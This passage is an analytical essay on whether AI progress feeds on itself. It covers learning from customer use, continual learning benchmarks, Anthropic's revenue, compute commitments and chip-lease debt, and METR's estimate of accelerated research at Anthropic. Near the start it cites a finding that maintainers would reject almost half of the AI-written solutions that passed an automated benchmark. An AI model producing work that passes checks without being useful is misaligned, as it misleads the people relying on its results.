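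Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they practise. Programmers have left vast amounts of actual code online, but for most other work the internet holds only descriptions and advice. For example, it has plenty of writing about negotiation but hardly any step-by-step records of people negotiating. A more efficient learner would need fewer examples, but it would still need some. Reed thinks simulation can't fill the gap either, because researchers can't grade performance at a task they don't understand. Some of the necessary facts also don't exist yet. For example, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them.

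Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the AI-written solutions that passed an automatic benchmark. This is good evidence that benchmarks overstate useful ability, but it doesn't show that training on automatically checked tasks fails to improve real work. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed share Reed's scepticism. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data, which AI systems or simulators generate, "a big mistake", because the world is far more complex than any simulator.

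Mathematics is the best evidence that AI can improve without learning from use. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can practise on an enormous number of problems without customers. AI's rapid progress in such fields helped change the mind of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had long stressed what models couldn't learn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

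The disagreement is partly about whether skills from checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones. Reed sees little sign that they do, and notes that companies still build practice tasks one at a time, with an engineer sometimes spending a week on a single failure. It is also about whether AI researchers could invent a system that learns new jobs quickly as they come up. Reed doubts that researchers could even recognise a good learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This doubt seems too strong, because researchers can build unfamiliar environments for this purpose, and some already have.

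Even if Reed is right that AI needs real-world practice, that practice doesn't have to come from sales. Reed acknowledges that AI companies could recreate parts of the economy, though it would take time and a lot of money. A well-funded developer could also pay firms to let its agents work there.

### Models that don't learn on the job

A chatbot can use a correction for the rest of a conversation, but its parameters don't change, so the next conversation starts without the lesson unless someone saves it. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues that this makes AI much less useful than a human employee. A biologist might need to recognise a type of immune cell on slides that one laboratory prepares in its own way. A person can learn this on the job. Engineers could train a model to do it, but a separate training process for each small task in each laboratory would rarely be worth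 building.

In an earlier essay, Patel compared the usual workaround, writing better instructions, to teaching the saxophone by letting each pupil try once and then giving written notes to the next. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that notes can go a long way when a model can read hundreds of thousands of words at once, write its own tools and retry as often as needed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in the same post, saw two differences of degree between AI systems and people: AI systems are worse at judging whether they have done well, and they learn less from each experience.

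Continual learning, in which a model keeps improving from experience after its original training, already works for some narrow systems. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested it on five years of machine data from the manufacturer Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Training on a new configuration can make a model forget the old ones. Methods designed to prevent this lowered cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

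General-purpose models were poor at learning from experience in 2026. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) gave them sequences of related tasks, such as answering 40 questions about a database with confusing labels. They ran each system with and without its earlier experience, and divided the difference in performance by the largest improvement still possible. The best system, which simply kept the whole history in its context, captured about 25% of that improvement and beat systems with specialised memory. Models often persisted with early mistakes even after feedback had shown them to be wrong.

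In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that leading models did not improve over 30 playthroughs of an obscure board game, even though they could take notes. By October, one of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, was achieving five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. Other leading models gained two or three. Comparing long and short runs of the same model is a sensible way to separate learning from higher starting ability. But a model's notes help only the agent that reads them. For the use loop to benefit, the developer would have to collect such lessons from many agents and build them into the model everyone uses.

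Patel had changed position on AI research but still held, in a late November discussion titled *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), that current models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities.

### Where the loop is strongest

The evidence is best for products like Tab, where millions of people do similar things and react within seconds. Their feedback reliably makes the product more pleasant to use, although the gains should shrink as common cases run out. Driving systems respond more slowly but keep benefiting from rare events. Coding agents are moving towards longer tasks, which will give developers fewer reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues expect each reaction to be more informative, because users will be judging finished work.

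For the most capable general models, customer data seems to be a useful supplement to simulation and computing power rather than the main source of progress. Patel observed in December 2025 that earlier feedback loops, including one based on chatbot use, had done little to reduce competition between the leading developers. If any of these loops had been strong and exclusive, the company with the most users should have pulled ahead of the others.

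Better continual learning could change this by letting agents bring back lessons from every job they do. Patel has called the possible result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", but also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see almost nothing new.

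## How revenue becomes computing power, and what limits it

Customers may matter more to AI progress as a source of money for chips than as a source of lessons. Outsiders long had to rely on leaks and executives' remarks to estimate what AI developers earned and spent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files before selling shares to the American public, provided much firmer figures in October 2026. Anthropic added newer results in November.

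### Run rate, revenue and commitments

Three of the figures in the November filing are easy to mix up. They appear together in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026):

| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Run-rate revenue, end of October | About $81 billion | Usage charges over 28 days and subscriptions over a month, scaled up to a year |
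| Revenue, July to September | $17 billion | What Anthropic earned in those three months |
| Purchase and lease commitments | $900.9 billion | What it has agreed to pay, nearly all of it for computing capacity, up to 2045 |

The $900 billion in commitments covers almost two decades, while the $81 billion run rate is an annual figure. About $70.7 billion of the commitments is due in the year after September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The run rate is also far above what Anthropic has earned in any year, because the company is growing so fast. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

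Anthropic also reported net losses of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. The first-half loss came mostly from revaluing convertible financing as Anthropic's shares gained value, which uses no cash, and the third-quarter loss probably did too. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, attributes the third-quarter loss largely to computing costs. That can't be right, because compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion that quarter, well below revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the adjusted operating margin for the third quarter at 11%.

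### Where a dollar of revenue goes

*Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 40 cents in early 2025. That spending took 48 cents of each dollar of revenue. Another 8 cents were operating profit, which leaves 44 cents for everything else, such as staff and sales. Part of that 44 cents probably goes to cloud companies. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales. This makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's than it is.

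The 48 cents pays both for serving customers and for developing new models. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving. If the whole 48 cents had gone to serving, the margin after compute costs would have been 52%, and every cent spent on research instead makes it higher. If the LessWrong estimate of 83–89% for Anthropic's leading models is right, serving takes 11 to 17 cents. The other 31 to 37 cents would cover research compute, free use and discounts.

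Research took a much larger share of revenue in 2025. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* collects projections from late that year that put Anthropic's revenue at $4.5 billion and its expenses at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training, or 91 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI spent even more relative to its revenue. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* summarises OpenAI's reported accounts for 2025, which show $34 billion of costs on $13.07 billion of revenue, with close to half of those costs paid to Microsoft.

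Research compute is the part of this spending that can improve the next model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic has added so much research compute that help from AI explains less than half of the recent speedup in the company's research.

Profits are far too small to pay for new data centres directly. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter was $974 million, so at that rate it would need almost ten years to buy one. Anthropic instead rents capacity under long contracts, and other companies raise the money to build it.

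### How closely spending follows revenue

The half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) can be split into approximate quarters, using Lorica's ratio and the 45% rise in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for the third quarter:

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% |
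| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

Anthropic's revenue rose about two and a half times in the second quarter, while its compute spending rose by 65%. In the third quarter, revenue growth slowed to less than 50% and compute spending rose by almost 80%. The company seems to have been buying compute to catch up with its sales. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) notes that the third-quarter bill included $5 billion of short-term capacity, which cost much more than it would have under a multi-year contract.

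Extra chips can also increase revenue. When a developer has more customers than it can serve, each extra chip brings in more revenue, and Anthropic was in that position for much of 2026. A better model raises both sales and investors' willingness to fund the developer. Quarterly figures can't separate these effects, though the order of events in 2026 suggests that chip purchases followed sales.

Over a longer period, we can estimate the elasticity of compute spending with respect to revenue by comparing their growth. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year at the third-quarter pace of 2026, according to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its revenue went from $41 million to about $68 billion a year at the same pace. Compute spending therefore grew about 92-fold and revenue about 1,650-fold, which gives

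ln 92 / ln 1,650 ≈ 0.6

So each 1% of extra revenue went with about 0.6% of extra compute spending. OpenAI's compute spending has grown threefold a year, and Epoch AI estimated in February 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year since reaching $1 billion. By the same calculation, each 1% of extra revenue at OpenAI went with about 0.9% of extra compute spending.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that compute purchases rise in proportion to output, an elasticity of 1. OpenAI's figure is close to that. Anthropic's is lower, at 0.6, mainly because it started by spending more than ten times its revenue on compute, with investors paying the difference, and that ratio had to fall. Once compute settles at a stable share of revenue, the two must grow at the same rate, so the 0.6 estimate is a poor guide to the future. Like other ratios of growth rates, it also doesn't show causation.

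Revenue has accelerated, but compute spending hasn't. You and Bye estimate that the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI grew about threefold in 2024 and more than fourfold in 2025. It then rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, a pace of about 7.5-fold a year. The two companies' compute spending grew at roughly steady rates of fourfold and threefold a year, without the self-acceleration that the revenue figures alone suggest. At Anthropic, much of the gap between revenue growth and compute spending growth came from earning more revenue per dollar of compute. That ratio rose fivefold in a little over a year, which can't continue for long, since customers would have to pay more and more for the same chip time.

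### Spending revenue before it arrives

Developers order chips long before they know how many customers they will have, so they have to act on a forecast.

OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $21 billion at the start of 2026, judging by You and Bye's figures. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. To do this, it needed its sales to grow enormously or investors to keep funding it. Its run rate had passed $40 billion by August, but that was still less than it planned to spend on compute.

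Anthropic was more cautious. In December 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained of companies that "pull the risk dial too far". He later said, in remarks quoted by Audience Intelligence, that Anthropic had planned for tenfold yearly growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. The company ran short of chips. It agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival xAI with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another xAI data centre. The price was up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic had spent on compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Tae Kim concluded in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Altman had been right and that Anthropic's caution would hurt it.

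Spending plans then rose within months. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion in 2026 to train and run their models, as Whizy Kim (2026) reported in *The great compute crunch*. By autumn they were on course to spend almost $80 billion, if OpenAI kept to its plan and Anthropic spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third.

Long-term commitments rose even faster. Anthropic's draft prospectus showed a compute bill of $518 billion, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). Six weeks after that report, the company disclosed total commitments of $900.9 billion. It may be able to get out of some of these, because $213.8 billion carries conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). But the total excludes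 another $150–175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

The schedule gives a rough idea of the revenue Anthropic must be expecting. After the first year's $70.7 billion, it has about $381 billion to pay over the 39 months to the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year. If compute stays at 58% of revenue, the company needs about $200 billion a year in revenue over that period. That is two and a half times its October run rate, a level it would reach in less than 18 months if revenue doubled every year.

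Customers have paid for most of what Anthropic has spent so far. By Mowshowitz's account, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in October, so it had used a net total of about $10 billion of investors' money. Its revenue in 2025 and the first half of 2026 came to about $21 billion. The unspent money still helps the company get more compute, because landlords and lenders are more likely to accept a long contract from a company with $131 billion in the bank.

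Some suppliers also invest in their customers. In April, Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion across ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Amazon would invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more later. Amazon is in effect funding some of Anthropic's purchases, though its investment covers at most a quarter of the promised spending.

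### Borrowing $50 billion on $9 billion of revenue

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines one buildout. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Its annualised revenue was then below $9 billion. By August 2026, Epoch AI had traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. Investors had agreed to much of that debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

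The larger part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom supplies. A separate company, set up for this one deal, borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the equipment, and Broadcom has promised to cover part of their losses. The debt comes in three classes:

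| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Class B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders because they are repaid last and have no guarantee. On the $24 billion of A2 debt, that difference comes to $660 million a year. Since part of it compensates for being repaid last, Broadcom's guarantee saves at most that much on the A2 debt.

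The remaining $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. Developers who already have land, permits and power connections borrow to construct the buildings, then rent them to Fluidstack, which rents the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even with this support, the debt at one site, Lake Mariner, carries an interest rate of 7.75%, according to Epoch AI's table of projects. Epoch AI's author suspects that lenders are worried about construction delays and the conditions attached to Google's support.

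The lenders financing the TPU lease were counting on Anthropic's revenue to grow. If the lease payments repay the debt evenly over five years, the principal alone comes to $6.9 billion a year. That was more than three quarters of Anthropic's annualised revenue when it announced the plan, but it is less than 9% of the October run rate.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That seems right for deals of this size, but this one depended heavily on its guarantors. Lenders put up only 13% of the TPU financing without Broadcom's support. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028, which would require about $700 billion at the price of the first deal. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as before, it would be backing around $600 billion of debt. A record of punctual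 payments might persuade lenders to accept weaker guarantees, as Epoch AI expects. Forkast reports preliminary plans for a second deal, for another $36 billion, which would take Anthropic's chip-lease debt to about $71 billion.

### If growth disappoints

The same arrangements could shrink spending as quickly as they expanded it. Suppose a developer with $80 billion of revenue signs contracts for new compute each year worth half the revenue it expects the next year. If it expects revenue to triple, it signs for $120 billion. If it expects revenue to grow by only 50%, it signs for $60 billion, so its orders halve even though its revenue is still growing.

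Contracts signed earlier would make the problem worse. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by usage and can leave at short notice, but some of its own contracts require it to pay for capacity it doesn't use. The company warned in its filing that it may take on obligations based on "revenue expectations that may not be realized". If revenue stayed at $81 billion, the $117 billion due each year between late 2027 and 2030 would exceed it by $36 billion, before paying staff. Anthropic's cash would cover that gap for a few years, but the company would have a strong reason to cut research compute first, since the chips that serve customers bring in money.

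If Anthropic defaulted on the TPU lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. The lenders would receive the proceeds, and Broadcom would make up the shortfall on the guaranteed debt, up to a reported $29 billion. But Anthropic would be most likely to default when demand for AI was weak everywhere. Other developers would then be trying to get rid of chips too, so the equipment would sell for the least when the lenders needed the money. Class B lenders could lose heavily, and Broadcom would face a large bill while its chip sales were falling. Few companies would then want to guarantee the debt for the next buildout.

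A bust of this kind would stop compute from growing quickly, but the chips already installed would still exist, and a buyer who got them cheaply could run them at a profit.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

Frontier developers have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Even with xAI and the leading laboratories at Google and Meta, the total was probably below half. The rest served smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and uses such as social media recommendation systems. The estimates for Google are especially uncertain, because outsiders don't know how it divides its chips among its AI laboratory, cloud customers and other products.

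Epoch AI gives an example of how quickly this room could run out. Suppose that the top two developers have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

It reaches 80% in just under five years. The world total has recently grown more slowly than this. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that continued, the top two would run out of room much sooner:

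| Years from the start | World total triples | World total grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 73% |
| 4 | 63% | Over 100%, which is impossible |
| 5 | 84% | |

The share would level off before then, since Google and Meta are unlikely to give up most of their chips. Once it does, the leading developers can grow only as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even after allowing for better chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Even if it only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

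Compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, because companies would add more chips each year and newer chips would be better. But it would grow much more slowly than in 2023–2026, when some of the money bought chips that would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

### Chips, power and construction time

Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Individual suppliers can grow faster for a while. Broadcom doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, partly by moving to a more powerful chip, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

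Extra revenue doesn't immediately produce extra chips when suppliers are already working at capacity. According to another entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor), rather than the processors themselves. Memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% in 2026. When memory makers can't expand quickly, part of any extra spending raises the price of memory. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that the chipmaker TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 and that its customers were asking for more.

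The cloud companies that buy most of the chips also face a financial limit. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their AI capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. In June, Epoch AI projected that total capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building, so their spending would also depend on what lenders and shareholders expect from AI.

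Sites with electricity are also scarce. A site needs a large power connection, completed grid work and permits, which a developer can't get quickly for an empty field. Anthropic and Fluidstack worked with several site developers in different power markets so they could build in parallel.

Turning revenue into computing power takes time. Anthropic announced its $50 billion plan in November 2025, and the lenders expect to have paid out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for TPUs by summer 2027, more than a year and a half later. For most of that time, the company was selling to a market many times the size it had planned for. Second and Ho (2025) argue in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that such delays will lengthen as projects get bigger, and that people forecasting AI progress pay too little attention to them. Longer delays slow the revenue loop and force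 developers to forecast demand further ahead, which makes both shortages and gluts more likely.

Demand outgrew supply in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while tokens processed grew about tenfold. The comparison is rough, because many of those tokens came from small models that need little compute. Epoch AI expected a shortage to raise prices for the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones, which would give developers more revenue from the same chips. The unsold servers that The Information described in late November suggest that the shortage had eased, at least for some types of chip.

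### Customers' budgets and cheaper rivals

Revenue can't outgrow the economy for long. The two leading AI developers were earning at a rate of about $100 billion a year in August, roughly a thousandth of world output. You and Bye calculate that if that revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Either growth slows within those six years or AI transforms the economy.

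Businesses have begun to resist their AI bills. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one company called the risk of customers switching to cheaper models "existential". Many businesses are trying open-weight models, which trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Open-weight models can hold prices down even though they earn their makers relatively little, because customers can pay any cloud company to run them. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms, which make many of the strongest open-weight models, have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

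Price cuts reduce research budgets by a larger percentage than they reduce revenue. Suppose a developer spends 30 cents of every dollar it earns on serving customers, and competition forces it to cut prices by 30% without attracting any new customers. Revenue falls by 30%, but the cost of serving stays the same, so the money left for research, staff and profit falls by 43%, from 70 cents to 40 cents per dollar of the original revenue. Extra sales at the lower price would recover some of this if the developer had enough chips to meet the demand.

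Some products don't cover their costs at current prices. Elon Musk said the cost of serving Grok Bot, an AI agent that runs continuously, was "unsustainably high" relative to revenue. An adviser quoted by Rubio-Licht expects laboratories to need outside funding unless they can improve at least two of three things: the prices they charge, the cost of each task and the useful life of their equipment. Anthropic's second-quarter profit shows that a frontier developer can cover its costs for a time, even while paying for research. It is too early to tell whether one can do so during a price war.

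### Coding agents, or the first of many markets?

You and Bye describe two ways to interpret the growth of 2026. In the first, coding agents became good enough for serious work around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and revenue jumped as programmers adopted them. Something similar happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI made $28 million in 2022 and reached an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, but its growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. On this view, spending on coding agents will level off once most companies have them, and the growth rate will fall towards that of an ordinary large technology company.

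The second interpretation is that coding was one of many thresholds. An agent that can handle large projects unsupervised might open another market, and an agent that can do most office work might open a much bigger market. Each would have its own period of rapid adoption, and total revenue could keep growing fast as long as AI kept crossing new thresholds.

Growth slowed in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the first quarter. Between the end of July and the end of October, it rose from a reported $65 billion to $81 billion, or 25%, a pace that would multiply it by about 2.4 in a year. The slowdown fits the first interpretation, but it doesn't rule out the second, which also predicts lulls between thresholds. Mowshowitz blames some of the slowdown on unpopular Anthropic models and stronger competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to pick up again. Forecasters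 have reason to be careful, because in February, just as the largest surge yet was starting, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic might already be slowing and that both companies expected slower growth in 2026.

A better test will come when a new model can do a kind of paid work that earlier ones couldn't. If revenue growth then jumps again, as it did after ChatGPT and after Opus 4.5, the second interpretation will look much stronger. If the model is clearly more capable but revenue growth barely changes, the link from capability to spending has weakened, and so has the revenue loop.

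Each new market also has to be larger than the last to keep the growth rate up. To triple from $100 billion, the two companies must add $200 billion in annual revenue, and to triple again they must add $600 billion. That isn't impossible, since knowledge workers produce more than $40 trillion of value a year, according to Anthropic's prospectus, and $600 billion is only 1.5% of that. But as Lorica observes, the value of people's work is not the same as what their employers will pay for AI. The next market might also open before there are enough chips to serve it, as happened in early 2026. Some of the new revenue would then come from charging more for scarce compute, and the chips it paid for would arrive a year or two later.

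## How computing power becomes better models

When new chips arrive, a developer can use them to train a larger model, or to run more experiments and find better algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, combines the two into one measure of capability:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Training compute for the leading language models grows about fivefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so effective compute grows about 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, larger training runs supply about 60% of that growth and better algorithms about 40%. The share from algorithms is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten, and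 better training data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress.

Larger training runs improve models fairly predictably, but each similar gain costs several times as much as the last. Many experiments on training methods yield nothing useful, but a method that works makes every later model cheaper to train.

Spending on compute may largely determine progress by both routes. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Time horizons and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. If investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, the two growth rates must be proportional, so halving the growth of compute would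 halve the growth of time horizons. But their model assumes that a software-only singularity can't happen, so it can't be used to test whether AI could speed up research without more chips.

### Have capabilities accelerated?

Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen faster since about the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best models' scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in time horizons sped up by 40% in October of that year.

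Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested what kind of acceleration this was. It fitted eight curves to each of four capability measures and judged each curve by how well it predicted later scores. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. On three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

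Two straight lines suggest a single change of pace rather than a self-accelerating loop. The test doesn't exclude a loop, because several upward-bending curves did well on individual measures. The three measures that showed acceleration also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

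Reasoning models arrived together with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute per answer. Both gave developers new ways to raise scores by using more compute, so purchased compute probably contributed to the 2024 acceleration even if no feedback loop caused it.

### Algorithms that need a lot of compute

Some algorithms help only large models, so a developer without many chips may never discover that they work. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) tries to find out how common such algorithms are. It measures each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute a developer would need to reach the same training error without that advance.

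On a small model with 165 million parameters, three advances that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5. For advances that depend on scale, the team used published results, which showed a gain of 10 to 50 or more. Josephson estimates that these advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

That percentage depends on very few inventions. Nearly all the scale-dependent advances the team found were either the transformer, the design behind today's language models, or derived from it. The team also left out reinforcement learning, a major source of recent progress. The finding supports the claim that the biggest breakthrough so far needed large-scale testing, but it is weaker evidence about the many smaller improvements developers make each year.

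Export controls limited DeepSeek's access to the best chips. It trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips to train the largest Llama 3.1. Better algorithms made up for much of the difference. But the most important ones worked best at large scale, and even 2.8 million chip-hours cost far more than most researchers could afford.

The researcher Tom Davidson objects that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer organisations can afford training runs near the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s.

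Companies with much less compute can stay close behind the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, yet the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only a few months. This is only weak evidence that new methods are cheap to discover, because followers can copy methods that others paid to find.

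### Can more researchers replace more chips?

Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive but the laboratory gets no new chips. If every idea needs a full-sized test, the extra ideas have to wait for chips. But progress speeds up if researchers can use their extra time to design smaller tests and discard bad ideas early.

Spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 gives conflicting evidence on whether compute and staff can replace each other, depending on how we count experiments. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that the two are easy to substitute. But models also grew, so an experiment near the frontier became more expensive. If we count experiments of that size, the ratio of experiments to staff hardly responded to prices, which suggests that neither can replace the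 other. The underlying data involve a lot of guesswork, so I wouldn't put much weight on either result.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on AI-assisted research comes from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses the company's internal data to estimate how much research had sped up and why. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

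METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is an internal version of Epoch AI's index:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
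| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Outsiders can't check most of the case because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could suggest a single jump with the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. Unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

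A single jump could have come from a bigger training run. Todd raised this possibility in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* because Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model perhaps five times as large. But Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

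Anthropic's own estimate was similar to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, and that a private version of its report put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. The two estimates aren't independent, because METR relied on Anthropic's data.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI itself, though this was a judgement rather than a measurement. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025.

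### How much faster researchers would have to work

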